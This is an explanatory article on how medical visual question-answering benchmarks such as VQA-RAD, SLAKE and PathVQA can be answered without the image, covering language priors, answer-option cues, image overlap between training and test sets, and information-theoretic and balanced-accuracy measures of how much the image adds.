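# How medical visual question-answering benchmarks can be answered without looking at the image

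## What medical visual question-answering benchmarks contain and how they are scored

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question about it and must give the answer. In medicine, the image may be an X-ray, an MRI scan, a photograph of a rash or a microscope slide, and the questions range from naming the organ shown to making a diagnosis. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images and questions with reference answers, and usually report the share of questions each model gets right.

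Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) presented VQA-RAD, one of the older medical benchmarks, in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. Closed-ended questions offer a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, while open-ended questions ask for free text. One closed-ended question in VQA-RAD is "Is the heart enlarged?", with the reference answer "yes". A radiologist answers it by finding the borders of the heart and comparing its width with that of the chest. A model may do something similar, or it may have learned that "yes" is more often correct, as it is for 57.7% of the closed-ended questions about size in the test set, and it gets the same score either way.

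The authors' tests give a hint of the second route. They trained an existing VQA model called MCB on their data, and it answered "yes" to the question about the heart but "no" to the same question in medical vocabulary, "Is cardiomegaly present?" In the test set, "no" is the more common answer to closed-ended questions about whether something is present, at 58.2%. The test set has 151 pairs of original and reworded questions, and the model's behavior differed within 48 of them.

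A shortcut is a signal that lets a model pick the right answer without the image reading the question was meant to test. The habit with "yes" and "no" is a shortcut called a language prior, meaning that certain answers tend to go with certain questions whatever the image shows. Answer options can also contain shortcuts. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exam question that shows a head CT of an injured patient and asks which of five statements about the injury is false. Four of the statements fit bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The fifth mentions torn bridging veins, which cause a different kind of bleed. A doctor could pick the fifth without seeing the scan because the four distractors (the options that are not the correct answer) agree with one another.

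### The main benchmarks

Eight benchmarks recur in this field. VQA-RAD contains questions that clinical trainees wrote about radiology teaching images. SLAKE, also in radiology, has questions in English and Chinese. According to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), some of these questions can be answered from the image alone, while others need outside medical knowledge. He, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Pathological Visual Question Answering*, built PathVQA from the captions of pathology images in textbooks and an online library. They count 32,795 questions, but many later papers give the figure of 32,799 from the first PathVQA preprint, by He, Zhang and Mou (2020).

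*PMC-VQA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses figures from biomedical articles. Evaluations such as *OctoMed* (2025) use its hand-checked test set of 2,000 questions. *OmniMedVQA* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) converts 73 image-classification datasets into questions and covers the most imaging types. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is larger but covers only chest X-rays.

The remaining two benchmarks are closer to written medical exams. MedXpertQA-MM is the multimodal half of *MedXpertQA*, which Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) assembled from licensing and specialty board exams. Its questions include patient histories and test results, and are on average about ten times as long as VQA-RAD's. The NEJM Image Challenge is a weekly web quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case has an image, sometimes a short case description, and five options on which readers vote, according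 to *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics*. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* notes that the quiz's images are cleaner than those seen in daily practice.

| Benchmark | Images | Questions | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 315 X-rays and CT or MRI slices of head, chest and abdomen | 3,515 (451 in the usual test set) | Yes/no, other short choices, free text |
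| SLAKE | 642 X-ray, CT and MRI images | 14,028 (1,061 in the English test set) | Closed choices and free text |
| PathVQA | 4,998 pathology images | 32,795 | Half yes/no, half free text |
| PMC-VQA | 149,000 article figures, about 80% radiology | 227,000 (2,000 in the checked test set) | Four options, or free text |
| OmniMedVQA | 118,010 images of 12 imaging types | 127,995 | Two to four options |
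| MedXpertQA-MM | About 2,850 scans, photographs, charts and tables | 2,000 | Five options |
| ReXVQA | 160,000 chest X-ray studies | About 696,000 | Four options |
| NEJM Image Challenge | Clinical images, one case a week | 945 up to early December 2023 | Five options |

The older test sets are small, and many of their questions share an image. SLAKE's 1,061 English test questions cover only 96 images. VQA-RAD's usual test set has 451 questions, so a score of 65% has a margin of error of about four points either way, and more after accounting for questions that share an image. Many published gaps between models on VQA-RAD are no larger than about four points.

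### What the model receives and how its answer earns a mark

Nearly all the systems now under test are vision-language models (VLMs), which join a language model to an image encoder so that they accept both text and images. *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (Kalpélbé, Adaambiik and Peng, 2025) surveys the ways of joining the two. One of the simplest is MiniGPT-4, whose developers kept an image encoder and a language model fixed and trained only a single layer to connect them. The encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, the connecting layer converts these into the form in which the language model represents words, and the language model writes a reply to the whole sequence. This design doesn't force the reply to depend on the picture, because the language model can still write a fluent answer to the text alone, as it could before the encoder was attached.

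The model gets the image, the question, any answer options and an instruction. For OmniMedVQA, Hu and colleagues tell the model that it will get a medical question with several options, only one of which is correct, and then list the options. Pokrywka and colleagues ask for only a small structured record containing the chosen answer. A program can then simply compare the option letter with the answer key, and accuracy is the share of matches.

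Many of the models that Hu and colleagues tested, especially the medical ones, did not reply with one of the options, so the team scored them in two other ways. In the first, a program measures how similar the model's free-text reply is to each option and counts the most similar option as the model's choice. The second computes the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the image and question, and counts the most probable option as its choice, so the model doesn't need to write a reply. The two methods can give the same model different scores on the same questions.

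Free-text answers are harder to mark. Exact match accepts only the reference wording, which works for "yes" but rejects correct paraphrases. Lau and colleagues therefore checked replies by hand and gave partial credit. For a lesion in the "right upper lobe", for example, the reply "right lung" earned half a point if the question had asked for the lobe. They also tried BLEU, a machine translation measure that rewards shared words, but it worked poorly. Answering "no" to every closed-ended question scored 0.832, while MCB, the most accurate model on those questions, scored 0.168.

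A better form of word-overlap scoring is still in use. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), on Google's medical VLM, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) both give average tokenized F1 on VQA-RAD and SLAKE. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. On the example above, "right lung" would get 0.4, while "right lower lobe" would get 0.67 even though it names the wrong place.

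A judge model avoids some of these problems. It is a second language model that checks whether the reply agrees with the reference answer. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* uses a GPT-based judge on radiology questions. *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) scores closed-ended OmniMedVQA questions by accuracy and uses ChatGPT-5.2 to evaluate free text. A judge can accept a paraphrase, but like exact match and F1 it grades only the reply, so none of these methods measures whether the image influenced it.

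Accuracy scores can be compared with two baselines. The chance rate is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% for yes/no questions and 20% for questions with five options. The majority-answer baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and it can be higher. In PMC-VQA, the correct option is B in about 31% of cases, while the chance rate is 25%. On the closed-ended questions in VQA-RAD's test set, Lau and colleagues got 48.9% by always answering "no" and 42.8% by always answering "yes" (the rest offer other choices, such as left or right). MCB's 60.6% on these questions is about 12 points higher than always answering "no".

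Both reference points change when researchers modify a benchmark, which they often do without renaming it. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses only the yes/no questions of VQA-RAD, with a different training/test split because the official one leaks data between the two sets. For OmniMedVQA, it removes the answer options and keeps only the question and the correct answer. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) drops the open-ended questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA so that all the remaining questions fit a single-choice format.

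Published scores for the same model can differ between papers. *MedUAG* (2026) reports 43.8% on OmniMedVQA for Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, while *Sage-Med* (2026) reports 65.9%. On SLAKE, the two papers' scores for the model agree to within a quarter of a point. The OmniMedVQA gap probably comes from differences in the subset, the prompt or the method of extracting the answer, and it is larger than most of the gaps between models in published score tables.

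### Language priors in everyday-image VQA

Researchers first noticed the problem of language priors in questions about photographs of everyday scenes. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined the general task with about 0.76 million questions on 0.25 million images. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) fed questions to three models a few words at a time. The simplest model had reached its final answer after half the words for 40% of the questions. They also tested 263 questions that were each paired with at least 25 images. The same model gave the same answer on at least half of the images for 56% of these questions. Two models with attention, which gives some regions of the image more weight than others, did so for 42% and 40%.

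Repeating the same answer to a question worked because the question writers could see the pictures, and they asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow covered it.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured these priors in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", without looking at the image, scored 87%. Balancing the answers over the whole dataset would not have helped much, because the overall distribution of answers, P(A), can be perfectly even while the distribution of answers to a particular question, P(A|Q), is still lopsided. A model without the image exploits P(A|Q).

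VQA v2 pairs most questions with a second image. Crowd workers saw the 24 images most similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They could not find one for 22% of the questions. A model that has only the question must give the same answer for both images in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong. When models trained on the original VQA data were tested on VQA v2, the accuracy of a question-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and that of MCB, which uses the image, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Retraining on the full paired data raised MCB to 59.1% and the question-only model to 43.0%, so the pairing had weakened the language priors without removing them.

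VQA v2's training and test questions still had similar answer distributions, so a model could still benefit at test time from answer priors memorized in training. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, therefore reshuffled the data into VQA-CP, a changing-priors split in which the usual answer to a type of question differs between training and test. For example, "white" might be the most common answer to "What color" questions in training and "black" in the test. On the VQA v2 version of the split, MCB dropped from 59.7% to 36.3%, and a question-only model from 43.0% to 16.0%. VQA-CP penalizes any use of base rates, including sensible use by a model that also reads the image, so the size of the drop overstates how little such a model uses the image. It does show that much of the original score depended on training and test having similar answer distributions.

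Those models learned their priors from the training split of the same dataset. Today's VLMs learned theirs from a much larger body of text, including medical writing, and reshuffling the benchmark does not remove them.

### Why the scores matter

Researchers present these scores as evidence that a model understands medical images. *MedUAG* introduces a model that interprets and generates medical images. To show that the model can interpret them, the paper reports 75.6% on VQA-RAD and 77.0% on OmniMedVQA, against 65.0% and 75.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Sage-Med* puts the same two benchmarks under a heading on comprehensive understanding.

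Pal and colleagues report that MedGemma answered 83.84% of 200 randomly chosen ReXVQA cases correctly, while the best of three radiology residents answered 77.27% correctly. They call this a milestone at which "AI performance exceeds expert human evaluation" in reading chest X-rays. Residents are still in training, so "expert" is generous. More importantly, the claim assumes that four-option questions about X-rays measure how well a model reads X-rays, as they do for a resident.

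*Medical-Checklist* (2026) tested four leading medical models on a simpler task, choosing the correct one of two captions for an image. It concluded that the models may not understand the images correctly, despite their excellent results on tasks such as medical VQA.

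## Why a model that ignores the image can still score well

How well a model can do without the image depends on how much the question reveals about the answer. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, quantifies this in bits. A yes/no answer that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. If "yes" has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

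Let Q stand for the question, V for the image and A for the correct answer. H(A|Q), the entropy of the answer given the question, is the uncertainty that remains after reading the question, averaged over all questions. H(A|Q,V) is what remains after seeing the image as well. The difference is the information the image adds:

I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

This quantity is called conditional mutual information. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), a paper on training VLMs, uses it to measure how much the image reduces uncertainty about the next piece of text a model generates.

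The definition assumes that the same question could go with many images. "Is the heart enlarged?" can be asked of any chest X-ray, so one can collect X-rays and count the answers. A long exam question about one patient occurs only once, so a model has to estimate the entropy of its answer. For everyday photographs, Goyal and colleagues computed a coarser measure, the entropy of the answers within each question type, averaged over the types. Their paired images raised this average by 56%. The full question contains at least as much information about the answer as its type does, so H(A|Q) can be lower than this average but not higher.

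### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes/no questions whose wording gives no clue to the answer beyond the type of question. Sixty ask whether an abnormality is present, and "no" is correct for 80% of them. The other 40 ask whether an organ is enlarged, and "yes" is correct for 70%. Answers in VQA-RAD are skewed in the same directions, but less strongly.

| Question type | Questions | "Yes" correct | "No" correct | Best answer without the image | Marks earned |
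|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 60 | 12 | 48 | "no" | 48 |
| Size | 40 | 28 | 12 | "yes" | 28 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | | 76 |

The best strategy without the image scores 76%, against 50% for random guessing and 60% for always answering "no".

The entropy is 0.72 bits for a presence question and 0.88 bits for a size question. Weighted by the number of questions, H(A|Q) is 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.88, or about 0.79 bits. If the image determines every answer, H(A|Q,V) is zero and the image adds all 0.79 bits. Across both types of question, the answers split 40/60, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. So the image provides about four fifths of the information about the answers, but a model can earn 76 of the 100 marks without it.

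Real images often leave some doubt about the answer, so the information an image adds to the question, I(A;V|Q), is smaller than the uncertainty left by the question alone, H(A|Q). In a reader study reported in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), two board-certified radiologists answered the same 200 yes/no questions about chest X-rays and agreed on 81% of them.

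The accuracy gained by adding the image is a poor measure of I(A;V|Q). Suppose the images in the presence questions are so blurry that they only sort the questions into two equal groups. "No" is correct 95% of the time in one group and 65% of the time in the other. It is still the best answer in both, so accuracy stays at 80%, even though the image adds 0.11 bits of information about the answer per question.

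A closer estimate compares a model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, with and without the image. *Multimodal QUD* (2026), a study of models that write questions about scientific figures, uses this difference but warns that it also depends on the model's calibration, meaning how closely its probabilities match the actual frequencies. In the example, a text-only model that put 99% on "no" for every presence question would have an average loss of 1.34 bits on those questions, instead of the lowest possible 0.72. Comparing it with a perfect image reader would make the image seem to add almost twice as much as it does.

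### What balanced accuracy corrects

Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity (the share of "yes" questions that a model answers "yes") and specificity (the share of "no" questions that it answers "no"). A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%, whatever the mix of "yes" and "no" questions. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, answered "yes" to every question about whether a finding was present. Its accuracy on those questions was 59.7%, but its balanced accuracy was 50.0%.

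In the worked example, the best image-free strategy answers "yes" to every question of one type and "no" to every question of the other. Over the pooled set, it gets 28 of the 40 questions whose correct answer is "yes" (70%) and 48 of the 60 whose correct answer is "no" (80%). Its balanced accuracy is therefore 75%, only one point below its accuracy of 76%. Within each question type, its balanced accuracy is 50%, because it always gives the same answer.

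The pooled figure also falls to 50% if "yes" and "no" are balanced within each type, with 30 of each among the presence questions and 20 of each among the size questions. The strategy then gets 20 of 50 "yes" questions and 30 of 50 "no" questions right. It is enough for "yes" to be equally common in both types. If "yes" were correct for 40% of each, balanced accuracy would be 50%, but always answering "no" would still have an accuracy of 60%. As with the everyday photographs, balancing only the pooled totals is not enough. If "no" is correct for 80% of 50 questions of one type and "yes" is correct for 80% of 50 questions of the other, the image-free strategy scores 80% on both measures.

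Lotfinia and colleagues built part of their question set this way, with 50 X-rays that show a finding and 50 that do not for each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal studies. On this part, MedGemma-27B-text, a language model given only the question, had a balanced accuracy of 49.5%. The researchers also computed AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random "yes" question as more likely to be "yes" than a random "no" question, where 50% is chance. The model's AUROC was 58.8% over the whole question set but exactly 50.0% within single findings. In the worked example, the corresponding figures for a text-only model are 75% and 50%. A text-only model can therefore beat chance on a pooled score by rating "yes" as more likely for the questions that tend to have that answer.

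### Why training may not correct the habit

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss on examples that each contain an image, a question and a reference answer. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Mirage* that this may teach the model to ignore the image, because VLMs usually start from a language model that already predicts text very well, and relying on that knowledge may be the easiest way to get the right answer.

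Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, state the idea as two propositions, which motivate a method for training models to depend on the image. Proposition 1 compares two ideal models. The first gives every answer its true probability given the question and the image, so no model can have a lower average loss. The second gives every answer its true probability given the question alone, which is the best a model can do if it ignores the image. The difference between their average losses is exactly I(A;V|Q).

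If the true probabilities of the answers are p and a model assigns them probabilities r, its average loss is the entropy of p plus a penalty that is zero only when r equals p. The best achievable loss is therefore H(A|Q,V) with the image and H(A|Q) without it, and subtracting the first from the second gives the result.

In the worked example, ignoring the image adds 0.54 nats per question to the model's loss (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Training can close this large gap only by making the model use the image. If one answer were correct for 99% of each type of question, the gap would be about 0.06 nats, and a model that never used the image would score almost as well as one that always did. The same argument applies to any input that can be nearly determined from the other inputs. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) makes this argument for robots that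 follow spoken or written instructions. In their training data, the instruction can usually be inferred from a camera frame, so ordinary training does little to teach a robot's control model to use the words.

Proposition 1 assumes that the model can represent any set of answer probabilities, and it concerns the average over the whole training distribution rather than a finite sample. Ahmed and colleagues state in a remark after the proof that the proposition does not show that training produces the image-ignoring model. If the image adds any information, the model with the lowest loss uses it, so their summary that the loss "cannot identify grounding" holds only if we ignore differences in loss as large as I(A;V|Q). They argue that training would still settle on a model that ignores the image because the language side of a VLM starts out close to its best performance and leaves the image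 side little error to learn from. This is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

The researchers also do not establish that I(A;V|Q) is small in practice. They ran five commercial and open models on ten sets of questions, and adding the image raised accuracy by as little as 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM and as much as 77 points on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. They say that such gains do not estimate I(A;V|Q). On MedXpertQA-MM the models averaged 41% without the image and 43% with it. If the text nearly settled the answers, a model with enough medical knowledge would score far more than 41%. The images may hold much information that these models failed to extract, or the models may have lacked the knowledge to use either source.

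Proposition 2 concerns what happens when the image is missing or belongs to a different question. In ordinary training every image is present and fits its question, so the loss never depends on how the model responds to a blank or mismatched one. Two models could have identical training losses and behave completely differently when the image fails to load. This follows directly from the definition of the loss, provided the training data contain no such cases. Some datasets do include unanswerable questions, such as VizWiz, a set of visual questions that Ahmed and colleagues mention.

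In the second half of the proposition, Ahmed and colleagues suppose that a model without the image averages its answers over the images that usually go with the question. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the average is close to an answer about that image. People tend to photograph, publish and ask about noteworthy things, so the imagined image would often show disease. Consistent with this, when Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images they had not supplied, it named diseases considerably more often than it called the image normal.

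Other models fit the supposition less well. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present when it got no image. When it and two other VLMs that normally use the image got the same picture of random noise with every question, they said "no" whenever they answered a question of this kind. A model that filled in a typical image for each question should have said "yes" at least sometimes.

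The two propositions describe different models. The image-ignoring model in Proposition 1 scores 76% on the worked example with or without the images. A model that reads images perfectly, but assumes the usual image when none is given, scores 100% with them and 76% without them. A high score on a text-only run therefore shows that the questions can be answered without the image, but not that the model ignores the image when it has one.

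### When a clue in the text is legitimate evidence

Doctors also use prior probabilities, so it is not obvious that a model should lose credit for using them. *InViC* (2026), a paper on medical VQA, takes the strict view that correct predictions should come from evidence in the image "rather than question priors alone". Asadi and colleagues agree because the benchmarks are meant to measure visual understanding, and they expect a well-behaved model to ask for a missing image instead of answering anyway.

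The opposing argument starts from how radiologists work. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, a review of 21 studies by Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, describes the use of clinical information as common practice. In one of the studies, Berbaum and colleagues (1986) showed 43 chest X-rays to six readers, who were significantly more accurate when they had a tentative diagnosis than when they had only the patient's age and sex. A 1988 study by the same group found that readers judged subtle fractures more accurately when the notes gave the location of the problem. However, Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) used 247 chest X-rays and found no significant difference when readers had a clinical history, though reading took 6.5 seconds longer.

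*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes an NEJM Image Challenge case of skin lesions in a recent immigrant from Pakistan. Without the image, GPT-4V reached the correct diagnosis by relying on how common the disease is in Pakistan. With the image alone, it got the case wrong. A doctor would also be right to consider where the patient came from, but the quiz respondents did not become more accurate as the accompanying text got longer, while the models did.

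The reader studies support using text together with an image, not in place of it. If 20% of patients have a condition, the prior odds are 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, a sign on the scan that is 16 times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A reader who uses the prior properly will change the answer when the scan is clear enough, while a model that ignores the image stays at 20% for every patient.

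Models often follow the text when it conflicts with the image. Buckley and colleagues took 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone and added a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found that clinical text that conflicted with the X-ray lowered every tested model's accuracy to between 17% and 34%, which is below chance. Replacing the image and keeping the original text lowered MedGemma's accuracy only from 76% to 72%.

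Where a prior comes from affects whether it is useful outside the benchmark. The prevalence of a disease in Pakistan is a fact about patients and remains useful in a clinic. The rate at which "no" is correct in a benchmark depends on how its makers picked the questions, and it may be quite different in a hospital. MedGemma-27B-text answered "yes" to 92.6% of Lotfinia and colleagues' questions about findings. It scored 91.8% on the part where every finding was present and 46.4% on the roughly balanced part.

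Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, propose judging for each question whether a cue lets the model bypass the ability that the score is supposed to measure, rather than rejecting certain kinds of cue altogether. A chest tube is the correct thing to notice if the question is about devices, but it may give away the answer if the question is whether the patient has a collapsed lung, because doctors insert such tubes to treat one. An arrow is part of the task when the question is what it points to, but it removes the need to search when the question is whether there is a lesion. Age and sex may be necessary for a diagnosis.

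By this criterion, GPT-4V's diagnosis of the patient from Pakistan is fair evidence that a system can help with diagnosis, but no evidence that it can read skin lesions. The claim that a model reads chest X-rays better than radiology residents is also about reading images, so it needs scores that a model could not get from the text alone. No one in the dispute defends cues such as a correct option that is longer than the others, since these give a doctor no information about any patient.

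Applying the criterion takes judgment. Wang and colleagues examined 1,347 candidates when they screened exam-style questions for devices and other traces of treatment that might give the answer away. They confirmed only 9 as shortcuts and left 48 as borderline.

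## What VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA give away

The cues in a benchmark come from how its makers chose the images and wrote the questions. Anyone can find many of them in VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA without running a model, by reading how the datasets were made and counting the answers.

### How clinicians wrote VQA-RAD

Lau and colleagues took their 315 images from MedPix, an open archive of radiology teaching cases. They chose only sharp images without arrows or circles, and used one per case so that each shows a different patient. Fifteen clinical trainees wrote the questions. For the first 20 images, each trainee wrote "free-form" questions, phrased as if to a colleague. Each question had to be answerable from the image alone and have only one correct answer. Many of the trainees were still learning to read scans, so the researchers also showed them captions with the imaging type, the plane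 and some of the findings.

For the next 20 images, each trainee wrote two new versions of another trainee's questions, working from the same images. A "rephrased" question asks the same thing in other natural words. For a "framed" question, the trainee picked the closest match from a list of templates and filled in the blanks so that the original answer still held.

These versions explain why papers disagree about the size of VQA-RAD. The total of 3,515 consists of 1,515 free-form, 733 rephrased and 1,267 framed questions. The released file has 2,248 entries, which equals the free-form and rephrased questions combined. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* and *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) both count 2,244, and neither explains the four missing questions. The usual test set has 451 questions in every version, but the training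 set has 1,793, 1,797 or, with the framed questions, 3,064.

Lau and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 types. Of the 2,248 free-form and rephrased questions, 800 ask whether something is present, 316 ask about position, 202 about abnormality, 185 about the imaging type and 171 about size. Only 24 ask for a count. The questions are typically five to seven words long, and most answers are a single word.

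### What the questions reveal

Question writers who are looking at the image tend to put some of what they see into the question. One VQA-RAD question is "What are the hyperdense lesions noted at the edges of the aorta?" ("hyperdense" means brighter than the surroundings on a CT scan). The reference answer is calcified atherosclerosis. A doctor can tell from the question that there are bright spots along the wall of the aorta, and these are usually calcified plaque, so the doctor could answer without seeing the scan. Another question asks which side of the heart border is obscured, so the reader already knows that part of the border is hidden and has little to choose between except left and right.

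In VQA-RAD, the body part also helps predict the imaging type and plane. All 107 chest images are X-rays, all 104 abdominal images are axial CT slices (horizontal cross-sections of the body), and the 104 head images are axial CT or MRI slices. If a question mentions the liver, a model can therefore infer that the image is an axial CT slice. "Axial" is the right plane for 208 of the 315 images.

MCB, the older VQA model that Lau and colleagues trained on their data, correctly answered 78.6% of the open-ended questions about imaging type and 72.7% of those about the plane, but none of those about abnormality or size. These scores don't show that MCB used the cue, since even a weak image encoder can tell a chest X-ray from a slice through the head.

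Among the free-form questions the trainees wrote, "yes" is correct 405 times and "no" 406 times, whereas the crowd workers who asked about everyday photographs wrote mostly questions with the answer "yes". The difference may be that clinicians often ask about a condition in order to rule it out. Any imbalance is within the question types. The table gives the counts for the 180 closed-ended free-form questions in the test set, calculated from the percentages that Lau and colleagues published.

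| Question type | Questions | "Yes" correct | "No" correct | Marks for the better of the two | MCB's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 79 | 33 | 46 | 46 | 52 |
| Size | 26 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| Abnormality | 24 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Imaging type | 15 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Plane | 12 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Six other types | 24 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| All | 180 | 77 | 88 | 101 | 109 |

Someone who knows only each question's type, and gives the more common of "yes" and "no" for that type, gets 101 of 180 right (56.1%). MCB beat always answering "no" by about 12 percentage points, but it got only eight more questions right than the question-type rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

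The rule's score is somewhat inflated because the rule was fitted to the test answers. But it never answers "CT" or "left", which are correct for some of these questions, so a rule that included such answers would score higher.

The imbalances are also uncertain. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely for presence questions, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 33 would still occur about one time in six. Most of the size questions seem to be about the heart, since "heart", "cardiac" and "cardiomegaly" are among their most frequent words. A trainee who sees a normal heart has little reason to ask about its size, which would explain why "yes" is the more common answer to these questions, but 15 "yes" to 9 "no" is weak evidence. VQA-RAD's answer counts are much less lopsided than those for questions about everyday photographs, and more of the clues that let its questions be answered without the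 image are in their wording.

### The same images in training and test

Lau and colleagues drew the VQA-RAD test questions at random from the free-form questions, without holding out whole images. Each image has about seven free-form and rephrased questions, so an image with a question in the test set nearly always has others in the training set. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), Google's paper on its Med-Gemini family of medical models, reports in an appendix that 202 of the 203 test images also occur in the training set.

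A model trained on this split can learn facts about a particular X-ray and recall them when the X-ray appears again with a new question. *BPI-MVQA*, a paper on a medical VQA model, makes the related point that a test question is probably easy to predict when its image resembles training images and its answer recurs across training questions. The model needs the image for this shortcut, but only to recognize it, so a test run without images would not detect the shortcut.

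The Google researchers add that some test questions are not new either, because VQA-RAD contains paraphrases that share an answer, but they do not count these cases. There are probably few among the 2,248 free-form and rephrased questions. About 48% of the free-form questions have a rephrased version, so 300 random ones should have about 145, and the test set already includes 151 rephrased questions. The framed questions, which reword free-form questions to fit a template, may be a bigger problem. Lau and colleagues define the training set as everything outside the test set, and there are 1,267 framed versions of the 1,515 free-form questions. Models trained on the 3,064-question version have therefore probably seen a framed version of most test questions, with the same answer, and could answer those from memory of the text alone.

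The test set also has only 300 separate questions. The other 151 are rephrasings of these, so about half of the 300 count twice.

In the replacement split, each image and all its questions appear in only one part. The split began in 2023 as a new validation and test split for the chest X-rays, and the Med-Gemini researchers extended it to all three body regions. Training has 785 questions, validation 728 and test 735. The researchers also kept the question types and the ratio of open-ended to closed-ended questions similar across the parts, because open-ended questions are harder.

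The new test set has 432 closed-ended questions (the table lists 144 for head images, but the totals only add up if that number is 124). Across both formats, 261 of its 735 questions, or 36%, ask whether something is present. The published tables don't divide the closed-ended answers into "yes" and "no", so a majority-answer baseline can't be calculated from them.

Scores on the two splits are not comparable, even though about 60% of the questions in each test set are closed-ended. Almost every test image in the official split also appears in its training set, while none do in the replacement split. The replacement split also has fewer than half as many training questions, and its test questions are different.

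Published comparisons sometimes ignore differences in training data and test split. In *Dragonfly*, Thapa, Chen and colleagues (2024) report 78.1% on VQA-RAD's closed-ended questions for their medical model and 69.7% for Med-Gemini, and conclude that theirs "consistently outperforms Med-Gemini". Their model was trained on VQA-RAD and scored on the official test set, whereas Med-Gemini was not trained on VQA-RAD and its score appears to come from the replacement split. Some of the 8.4-point gap may reflect a better model, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

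Images can also leak into training data from other datasets. VQA-Med 2019, another medical VQA dataset, takes its images from MedPix too, and the Med-Gemini researchers removed 32 of its images from their training data because VQA-RAD contains them. The *MedGemma Technical Report* uses the replacement split for VQA-RAD to avoid the image overlap.

The overlap matters less for a model that has never trained on VQA-RAD. The concern for such models is contamination, meaning that the benchmark was in their pretraining data. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, compared test images with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles that many VLMs train on. At most 0.9% of VQA-RAD's images had an extremely close match, about what their threshold would produce by chance. They recommend VQA-RAD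 as the safer choice for avoiding contamination, but this recommendation doesn't cover its official split.

### SLAKE and its knowledge base

SLAKE contains 642 images annotated by physicians, along with a medical knowledge base. *UnICLAM* (2022), a paper on a medical VQA model, reports that the dataset covers 11 diseases and 39 organs. The questions fall into ten groups: imaging type, plane, organ, position, abnormality, size, shape, color, quantity and knowledge.

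A model can answer a knowledge question without the image if the question names its subject. Consider two invented examples. "What does the heart do?" has the same answer for every picture, so a model that has the knowledge base or was trained on ordinary medical text can answer it blind. "What does the largest organ in the picture do?" requires the model to identify the organ first, but only a few organs are large in a chest or abdominal scan, so a guess would often be right.

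SLAKE's language is also unusually uniform. Hong, Song and colleagues (2023), in *BESTMVQA*, a system for comparing medical VQA models, give the following counts.

| Dataset | Questions | Open-ended | Distinct answers | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 3,515 | 1,420 | 557 | 1,288 |
| SLAKE (English) | 7,033 | 4,252 | 234 | 306 |
| PathVQA | 32,795 | 16,362 | 4,946 | 5,095 |

Each distinct answer in SLAKE is used for 30 questions on average, compared with six or seven in VQA-RAD and PathVQA. About 60% of SLAKE's English questions are open-ended, but a model trained on the dataset can treat them as a choice from a short list, so the chance rate is not necessarily near zero. For example, "What modality is used to take this image?" allows free text, but SLAKE contains only X-rays, CT and MRI, so a random guess among the three is right a third of the time. A language prior depends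 on how unevenly the answers are spread within each type of question, which these averages don't show.

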